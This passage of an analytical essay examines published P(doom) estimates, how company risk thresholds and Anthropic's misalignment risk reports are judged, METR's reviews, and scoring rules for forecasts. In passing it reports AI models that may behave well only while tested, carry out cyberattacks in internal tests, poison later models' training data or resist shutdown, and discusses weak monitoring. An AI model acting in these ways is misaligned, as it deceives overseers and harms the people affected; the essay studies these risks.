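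However, three earlier anonymised surveys had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. In one of them, 75 people gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. It offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The two surveys also reached different people. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, compared with 2% in the other survey. The MIRI staff gave a median of 70% on the second question. Since two anonymised surveys can differ this much, comparing one of them with public statements reveals little about the effect of anonymity.

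The respondents from OpenAI gave a median of 26% on the same question. Anonymous answers do little to advertise a product, so this is some evidence against the advertising theory. The figure is also far more definite than the public position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Shendruk lists only as "above 0%". But Altman answered a different question five years later, and few OpenAI employees took part in the survey.

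Hinton's testimony suggests that employers restrain what people say. He said he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He first gave a figure of about 10% that same year, so there is no earlier number to compare it with. Hubinger spoke out while still at Anthropic, so this restraint is not universal.

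A financial interest could also push someone's estimate in either direction. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, marks the heads of AI companies as having a conflict of interest, but adds that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. The head of an AI company might gain if a high estimate makes the company's product seem powerful, but lose if it makes the product seem lethal. A listener therefore can't tell from the conflict of interest alone whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

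### The chance if nobody acts

A sincere number can work as an argument for regulation if it assumes that there won't be any. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 25% if governments leave AI alone and 5% if they regulate it well. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that they will regulate it well. Her overall probability is

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 5% = 13%.

Suppose a researcher puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 25% if governments don't act, but only a little over half that overall. She is being honest if she tells a newspaper "25% unless governments act". If the newspaper drops the condition, readers will think 25% is her overall estimate.

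Journalists can also add a condition to an estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported Hubinger's estimate as the risk "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger stated no such condition in the sentence where he gave the number. Adding it turns an estimate that already allows for whatever safeguards he expects into a warning about what could happen if people are careless.

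The conditional number is often the right one for a legislator to use. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that everyone was sure of deflecting. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because the risk was so low. The researcher's 13% likewise already factors in the regulation that the legislator is deciding on.

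A legislator deciding whether to regulate AI needs two estimates of the probability of catastrophe, one without regulation and one with it. A researcher who says 25% without regulation and 5% with it thinks regulation would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, while one who says 25% and 24% thinks it would reduce the risk by only one. A campaigner who gives only the first estimate has left out how much regulation would help, and an interviewer can easily ask for the second.

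The same reader doubted that anyone could define the first number for AI. Companies need their products to follow instructions, so they do some safety work even when no law requires it. Forecasters may therefore imagine quite different worlds "without safeguards".

### Whether the number deserves to persuade

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection applies even if every speaker is sincere. They say there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar cases, such as the accident data insurers have on drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is a theory, such as the physics astronomers combine with observations of small asteroids to estimate how often large ones strike, but no comparable theory exists for superintelligence. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People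 are used to percentages that come from data, so they give a percentage more weight than it may deserve. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that journalists who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. A hunch stated as a percentage can therefore persuade people as a measurement would, even if the speaker never meant it to.

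Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first would score better on a common scoring formula. If both answer the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a chance below 1%. A contest devoted to rare events could therefore expose people who habitually exaggerate, though it couldn't show that the winners understood superintelligence.

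They also argue that the same formula encourages high numbers, because a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. They are more exact in a footnote, where they say she should report the average. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, she should report 3.7%. That is well above the middle value, but it is her credence, so she isn't exaggerating.

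Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. In their view, people who want governments to restrict freedom rely on high estimates and have to justify them. This is a reasonable rule about who should provide evidence, but it doesn't show whether the published numbers are too high or too low on balance. A reader objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about a probability they think nobody can estimate.

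Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, pressed them on the same point in a reply, asking how large this increase would be. She argued that everyone forecasts, and that people who use words such as "negligible" do it less clearly. In her example, a sceptic gives extinction a probability of one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand implies a current probability of at least one in 100,000, ten times what he said. The inconsistency supports her argument, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

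Hickman also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, another event without an obvious set of past cases. Metaculus forecasters together gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still printing flat denials. Russia invaded on February 24. This example supports forecasting, but the forecasters learned the outcome within three months, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true. Hickman thought the exact spread of P(doom) figures mattered less than identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting progress in AI, so the disagreement is over whether a probability of extinction itself should influence the law.

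### What speakers use the number for

People can make public predictions for reasons other than sincere forecasting or manipulation. Harford writes that they most often do it to make conversation, much as they talk about the weather, but also to attract attention, build a reputation or help somebody make a decision. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, wasn't especially accurate but did well by advertising his successes. Harford adds that an accurate number can still be useless, as when a maker of mainframe computers forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering that laptops and game consoles might supply it. He doubts that exchanging P(doom)s is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

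Yudkowsky dislikes the practice too, although lists of P(doom)s usually include him. He advised in 2008 against turning a non-numerical judgement into something that looks like a numerical probability, and has since said that forcing rough intuitions into this form may distort thinking. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. A person who wants a ban could then ask for one and would have no need to exaggerate a percentage. Other people who work on AI safety replied that policies mostly reduce risks rather than eliminate them, so a useful answer still requires probabilities. Two people with the same credence might also want different policies because they disagree about how much would be lost by slowing AI down.

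Hinton has explained most directly what a speaker uses the number for. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's estimate had no basis in science or research. In an interview with the Guardian in October 2026, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. 凤凰网 reported him as saying, by way of comparison, that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. The same week, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

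This sounds like advocacy, but unlike Dev, Hinton was open about his purpose. The comparison would also work at almost any number, because few people would get into a car with even a 1% chance of overturning. Still, Hinton doesn't seem to think all numbers are equally good. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC in September that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. He apparently believes that the risk is well above 1%, has no precise credence beyond that, and uses 10% to get the message across. Listeners will understand him better if they take the number as a rough minimum for alarm rather than as a forecast.

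### Who takes the job

Safety researchers tend to give high probabilities of catastrophe, and their salaries depend on people taking the danger seriously. Their estimates could reflect advocacy, but the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried chose to work on safety.

Suppose that of 1,000 young computer scientists, 100 put P(doom) at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. Half of the worried ones go into AI safety, as do 2% of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones. Their average P(doom) is about 23%, compared with 3.5% among everyone else, even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind.

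Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of selection as a source of bias, and they are right that the safety field's average would be a poor guide to what computer scientists generally believe. But selection doesn't make any individual in the field insincere. It also works on the other side. LeCun isn't worried, and he might not have founded the AI company he runs if he had been more worried.

If selection explains the high numbers, safety researchers should have been worried before they took the job, whereas if interest explains them, their estimates should rise once their income depends on the danger. Amodei's debate in 2013 fits selection, but that is only one case. No published study appears to have recorded people's P(doom) before and after they entered the field. Even a rise wouldn't show that interest was the cause, because people who study a danger full time may learn something about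 it, and their colleagues may persuade them.

There is very little direct evidence about whether people who publicly state a P(doom) believe their numbers. It consists mainly of what a few of them have said about themselves and what Coxon says he heard in private. The surveys and resignations make it unlikely that the worry as a whole is invented, but they can't show whether a particular person who says 10% believes 4%, 10% or 20%.

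Even proof that someone had a motive for stating a probability wouldn't show that the probability was wrong. If an electrician says that a house needs rewiring, the owner has reason to discount his opinion, because he would get the work. But the wiring may still be faulty, so it is sensible to ask him to point out the fault or to call another electrician. Listeners have the same reason to discount Huang's opinion, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer of them if governments slowed AI development. They can still examine the reasons given on each side, such as whether AI systems will resist being switched off, without knowing what the speakers privately believe.

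## Company risk thresholds and the judgement that a risk is acceptable

Unlike most people who state a P(doom), AI companies have to act on their estimates. Before a company sells a new model or lets its staff use one, somebody has to decide that the risk is acceptable. That decision always combines a probability with a view of the stakes. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can separate the two when they announce a conclusion.

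### Accepting a hypothesis

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough.
3. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
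4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

For example, someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, *inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so a scientist who declares it safe will mislead one group of users or the other. If she says it is 99.9% likely to be safe, each group can apply its own standard.

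Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, so she still has to decide whether her evidence is strong enough. But a person can be 99.9% confident in something without accepting a second hypothesis about her own confidence, which weakens his reply. Katie Steele gave a more practical answer in 2012. Scientists who advise governments often have to fit a complicated opinion into a simple scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10% and "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%. An expert whose estimate is around 10% has to choose between these phrases, and she can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm.

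Stakes can affect which hypothesis she accepts, or which phrase she picks, but they give her no reason to change her credence. Isaac Levi, another critic of Rudner, distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only the second requires this sort of value judgement. Releasing an AI model is an action, so even Levi would agree that a company needs a view of the stakes to call its risk acceptable.

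### How low is low enough

Take a company that is deciding whether to release a model. Let B be the benefit if all goes well and L the loss if the model causes a catastrophe, both compared with not releasing it. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the release is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the company's risk threshold. It is 1% if the loss would be 99 times the benefit, and 0.01% if the loss would be 9,999 times the benefit. Two executives who agree that p is 0.5% will therefore disagree about the release if one accepts the first estimate of the loss and the other accepts the second.

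When a company announces that a risk is acceptable, outsiders learn only that its estimate of the risk is below its threshold. One company might put the probability of catastrophe at 3% and tolerate up to 5%, while another puts it at 0.005% and tolerates up to 0.01%. They could issue identical press releases, although the first company thinks a catastrophe is 600 times as likely as the second does.

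Rudner wondered what probability of safety the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before they tested the first atomic bomb, since some had feared an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an answer from Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. He told her that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By the formula, that threshold corresponds to counting the loss as about 333,000 times the benefit. The physicist Hans Bethe later denied that the calculations had left any such chance. A stated limit like Compton's still lets outsiders see how much weight a decision-maker gives to disaster.

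The formula assumes that there is no danger if the company holds back. A company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless will set a higher threshold. If p₀ is the probability of catastrophe when it stops, the release is worthwhile when

p < (B + p₀ × L)/(B + L).

With a loss of 99 times the benefit and a p₀ of 5%, the threshold rises from 1% to 5.95%. This increase may help explain a dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from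 the frontier. Someone who believes that will see a large disadvantage in stopping alone. But if every company reasons this way about its rivals, they may all accept a risk of nearly 6%, even though each would have refused anything above 1% if it were the only developer.

The threshold also depends on whose benefit counts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Suppose anyone would lose 990 units of utility in a catastrophe, and a release would bring an employee with shares 110 units and a member of the public 10. Even if the two agreed completely about how dangerous the model is, the employee's threshold would be 110/1,100, or 10%, and the other person's would be 10/1,000, or 1%.

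A threshold also needs to specify a time period. A company that releases six models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, runs a risk of about 26% over five years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. Even a ceiling of 0.1% a month would allow a risk of about 6% over five years.

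### What extra wealth is worth

The economist Charles Jones quantified the benefit and the loss in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a paper about when AI progress should continue and when it should stop. In his simplest example, AI makes people 10% richer each year but brings a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the wealth. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a person's annual consumption.

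One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of the value of life at risk. People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. They eventually reach that point because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as they get richer. How soon they reach it depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income is worth the same. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

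| γ | Years before switching AI off | How much richer people become | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

For γ = 1, the relative value of life starts at 6 and grows by 0.1 a year, so it takes 40 years to reach 10. For γ = 2, utility can be written as 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and starts at 1, so the relative value of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57.

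Everyone in the table agrees that the risk is 1% a year, but they tolerate total risks ranging from 2.4% to 33% because they disagree about the value of being very rich. Curvature also limits what a single gamble could be worth. With a γ of 2, utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth could add at most 1, while extinction would take away 6. By the threshold formula, nobody with those values should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. With a γ of 1, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune would justify almost any risk.

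These figures count only the wealth of people now alive. Jones found that people should tolerate considerably more risk if AI would also help them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money. Giving weight to future generations would lower the risk people should tolerate, since extinction would also prevent those generations from ever living.

Gan avoids having to value extinction by having a regulator set a budget for how much service AI customers may lose, then reduce the risk as far as that budget allows. In one scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting probability doesn't change whether customers or AI development should give up the computing power, so people with very different P(doom)s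 could agree on that. But the budget doesn't determine whether a remaining risk of 51% is acceptable, and most people would surely say it isn't.

### Thresholds for what a model can do

The best-known company policies set *capability thresholds* and have mostly avoided probabilities. Each threshold describes an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's policy has included one for models that would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar one for models that would help novices, and separate thresholds for hacking and for AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

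A capability threshold postpones deciding how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and what counts as sufficient depends on B and L.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how much risk is too much, in terms of probability and severity, and use this to help set capability thresholds. They said companies should base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates weren't yet reliable enough.

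The first step might go like this. Imagine a regulator who will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a successful biological attack using AI. About 20 groups a year would try one, and safeguards would stop 95% of them from getting the model's help. If q is the chance that a group with the model's help succeeds, then roughly

20 × 0.05 × q = 0.0001,

which makes the highest tolerable q 0.01%. A regulator who would tolerate a yearly risk of 1% could accept a model that gave each group a 1% chance, a hundred times higher. Evaluators working for these two regulators would be looking for very different models. In practice, nobody knows how many groups would try or how well the safeguards would work.

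Older industries already use probabilities to set safety targets. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and aircraft designers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion hours of flight. Engineers can estimate such small numbers by measuring how often parts such as pumps and valves fail and working out which combinations of failures would be disastrous. AI developers have no comparable list of parts whose failure rates they can measure. An official limit could also make their estimates worse, because a team that must stop at 1% and calculates 1.3% has a strong reason to keep revising its assumptions until it gets 0.9%.

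A company can act on a capability threshold while unsure whether a model has crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), against theft of the model and its use in making weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the need for these safeguards, as it had for every earlier model, although it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

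Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of D if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger, p, is above C/D. If D is 50 times C, the company should act once p exceeds 2%. The same reasoning justifies making a smoke alarm sensitive. Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 is therefore compatible with either a 3% or a 60% credence that the model had crossed the threshold.

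Anthropic has a different threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company thinks the danger may begin when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI started to help. In August 2026 it judged that this hadn't happened yet, but said it was less confident than before. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed what METR called an early warning threshold by July 15.

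Anthropic acted in 2025 when it was only plausible that a model had crossed the line. A stricter standard of proof may be justified this time, because blocking questions about weapons inconveniences few customers, whereas slowing AI research could make the company lose its lead. When C is larger, p has to be higher before acting is worthwhile. But an early warning is useful only if people respond while they are still unsure. And if what the company would lose by responding influences whether it says that a model has crossed the line, "not yet crossed" mixes credence with stakes, as Ben's 10% did.

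### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has also published several assessments of the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. A report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview in April, and *Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's newer models in August.

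| Published | Main models | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings suggest that the risk has risen, but they don't show by how much. They could fit a probability that rose from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1%, or one that rose from 0.5% to 0.6% to 0.7%. SiliconANGLE attributes the change in August to incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

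Some of the numbered claims in the August report concern only probability, while others also concern stakes. Anthropic calls *unknown severe pervasive misalignment* "very unlikely", which is a claim about probability. But it describes the "expected harm" from known misalignment as "low", and expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. A reader who disagreed that expected harm is low might think that misbehaviour is more common than Anthropic believes, or that each case would do more harm.

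It is possible to put rough bounds on part of the argument. Besides calling unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. On the climate panel's scale, very unlikely means at most 10%. If "somewhat likely" means at least an even chance, the safeguards would fail at most half the time. The risk from this source could then be anything up to

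10% × 50% = 5%.

That upper limit is five times the threshold for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a release would be good, and 500 times the threshold for someone who thinks it would be 9,999 times as bad. Anthropic's staff may well have meant a much smaller number, but the phrases don't require one.

Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained the new models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic thinks that each makes hidden misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its overall claim is stronger than any of the four. This can be sound reasoning if the lines of evidence are independent. For example, if the odds of safety start even and each line triples them, four independent lines raise them to 81 to 1, which leaves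 a 1.2% chance of danger. If all four depend on the same assumption, they may together be worth little more than one, and the chance of danger could be as high as 25%.

The assumption that models behave normally during tests could affect several lines at once. A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. METR (2026) raised this as its main disagreement when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

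Small risks can also add up. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered eight main ways in which a misaligned model might cause a disaster, such as poisoning the training data of later models or influencing decisions inside governments. If each had a 0.2% chance, many people would call each risk very low, yet the total would be about 1.6%. An overall rating therefore has to account for all eight, and readers can't check the total when the individual risks aren't given probabilities.

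### A best guess and what the evidence can exclude

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of the August assessment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

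A headline could truthfully say that METR agreed with Anthropic, or that METR found its evidence inadequate. The two statements fit together because a best guess and a credence can differ a great deal. An evaluator might think there is a 90% chance that a company's methods work, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that they have missed something serious, in which case the risk is 10%. Her best guess is the first possibility, but her overall credence in catastrophe is

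0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

Nearly all of that comes from the possibility she thinks less likely. If her threshold is 1%, she should oppose the release even though she agrees that the risk is probably very low.

A favourable assessment is stronger evidence of safety if its methods would be likely to notice a higher risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it, and the assessment correctly clears a safe model 95% of the time. If the assessment would clear a dangerous model only 5% of the time, a favourable result cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would clear a dangerous model 60% of the time, the same result cuts the chance only to 6.6%, although the company could publish the same verdict in both cases.

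In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a risk but found the support for it inadequate. Anthropic had claimed in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of reports of such automation, both available only after the model's release, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

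A hypothetical survey shows the problem with small samples. If 20 employees test a model and none of them says it could replace a researcher, the best estimate of the share who would say so may be zero. But if 14% of all employees held that opinion, a random sample of 20 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The survey therefore can't confidently rule out 14%, and a company that wants early warning should care more about that number than about the zero.

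METR's access to evidence has also varied. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing, and they didn't change any conclusions before publication. The evaluators saw much more evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently.

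### Who gains from a low rating

A risk rating of "high" rather than "low" could force a company to delay a product. The company's own staff usually produce the rating and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a wish to release the model can influence both, even if nobody lies. If three reasonable methods put the risk at 0.4%, 0.9% and 2%, and the threshold is 1%, a team with a deadline can easily find flaws in the method that gave 2%.

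Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that senior people, such as chief executives and members of safety committees, still make the most important decisions about whether to go ahead. But competition gives companies a reason to hand more of the process to AI agents, because waiting for a person slows it down. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's staff review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of AI activity that its monitoring systems flag each week. They expect companies to start letting AI agents authorise some major decisions too. An outside auditor would then have to find out how the agents weigh a delay against the risk of a catastrophe, which is already difficult to find out from executives.

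Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" even though it thought the evidence might have supported "very low". This is some evidence that it doesn't always choose the most convenient rating. But "low" still allowed the company to continue, so a rating that forced it to withdraw a profitable model would be much stronger evidence.

One possible remedy is for a regulator or an independent board to set the threshold before anyone estimates the risk, and for the team making the estimate to have no authority over the release. The team would still feel pressure, because it would know what the company hoped to hear. Cotra, who works with METR, would rather have companies and outside evaluators publish much more of their evidence. She argues that company claims about the loss of control over AI are now too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Publication would also bring in scientists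 who have less to gain from a fast release, and let people judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

Her proposal resembles the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted, in which experts supply the evidence and probabilities and other people supply the stakes. It has a drawback in AI, because competitors may be able to use evidence about how a company speeds up its research to speed up their own. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions. The reason is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence it applies to.

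### A margin that people can see

Engineers solved a version of this problem long ago. Regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service. The engineers involved all know about this margin, as they do with a bridge's safe load.

An AI company could treat its estimates the same way. Suppose it has a risk threshold of 1%, wants a safety factor of three, and believes the risk from a model is 0.2%. It could multiply the estimate by three and announce a risk of 0.6%, or keep the estimate at 0.2% and lower its threshold to 0.33%. Both methods always lead to the same decision. But the public sees the risk the company actually believes in only if it uses the second method, which keeps anyone from counting its caution twice.

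Uncertainty about a risk doesn't justify a margin by itself. The evaluator's 1.09% already included her doubts about the company's methods, so raising it because of them would count them twice. A better reason is that estimates made under commercial pressure probably tend to be too low. Some people also dislike unknown probabilities in themselves, and they can say so when they set the threshold.

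Another reason is that the choice is rarely between releasing a model now and never releasing it. Take the company whose possible loss is 99 times its benefit, and let p be 0.8%. That is under its 1% threshold, and releasing the model now has an expected value of

0.992 × B − 0.008 × 99B = 0.2B.

If the company could wait six months, give up 5% of the benefit, and learn for certain whether the model was dangerous, the expected value would be 0.95 × 0.992 × B, or about 0.94B, almost five times that of not waiting. The advantage would be smaller in practice because real tests don't give certainty and rivals keep advancing, but a company can still be wrong to take a risk now even if it is below the threshold.

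Companies have some good reasons to avoid publishing such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a figure like 0.2% may look like a measurement when it is a group's considered hunch. A range would be more honest, provided the company explained which part of the range would change its decision. Lawyers may also object. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely for an accident if it had weighed the cost of safety against the lives at stake. An AI company that wrote down its threshold might therefore be worse off in court than one that had never worked it out.

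Rudner thought that scientists who refused to examine their value judgements would still make them, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". The same is true of a company that releases a model without stating a threshold, because the release implies that somebody found the risk low enough. A regulator could reduce the legal disadvantage of disclosing that judgement by requiring every developer to file figures for its estimated risk, its safety factor and the highest risk it would accept.

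## Paying forecasters for accuracy, and why extinction defeats it

A regulator who makes AI developers file risk estimates can't assume the estimates match what the developers believe. For everyday events such as rain, one remedy is to pay forecasters according to how accurate their forecasts are. Economists call a payment formula a *proper scoring rule* if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting her credence.

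The most common is the quadratic rule, a version of which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Suppose Nora forecasts whether a river will flood this year and reports a probability of r. Out of a possible $100, she receives the fraction

1 − (1 − r)² if the river floods, and 1 − r² if it doesn't.

The squared terms penalize Nora for the distance between her report, r, and what happened. If her credence in a flood is p, raising r adds to her expected payment at the rate 2p(1 − r) through the case where it floods, and subtracts from it at the rate 2(1 − p)r through the case where it doesn't. The two rates are equal when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which gives r = p. So if she thinks a flood is 5% likely, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 5%.

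Any other report lowers her expected payment by (r − p)² times the prize. Saying 15% would cost her only $1 on average, so she needs very little reason to do it.

### Insurance inside a forecast

If Nora says 5%, she gets $9.75 if the river floods and $99.75 if it doesn't. If she says 15%, she gets $27.75 if it floods and $97.75 if it doesn't. The higher report works like insurance. She gives up $2 in the likely case to gain $18 in the unlikely one, and someone who dislikes risk may well make that trade.

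Let u be her utility for money and u′ the extra utility she gets from one more dollar. Each side of the earlier balance now has to include what the money is worth to her:

p × (1 − r) × u′(1 − (1 − r)²) = (1 − p) × r × u′(1 − r²).

Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(1 − (1 − r)²)/u′(1 − r²).

The last fraction compares the value of a dollar in a flood with its value when there is no flood. If every dollar is worth the same to Nora, the fraction equals 1 and the rule rewards honesty. If she thinks a flood is unlikely, she receives the smaller payment when one happens. If she is also risk-averse, a dollar is worth more to her in that case, so she reports a higher probability of a flood than she believes.

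For logarithmic utility, where each doubling of the payment is worth the same, u′(x) is 1/x. The best reports are as follows.

| Credence | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% |

Risk aversion thus pulls every report towards 50%. A risk-averse forecaster who thinks a disaster is unlikely will report a higher probability than she believes, even if she cares only about protecting her fee.

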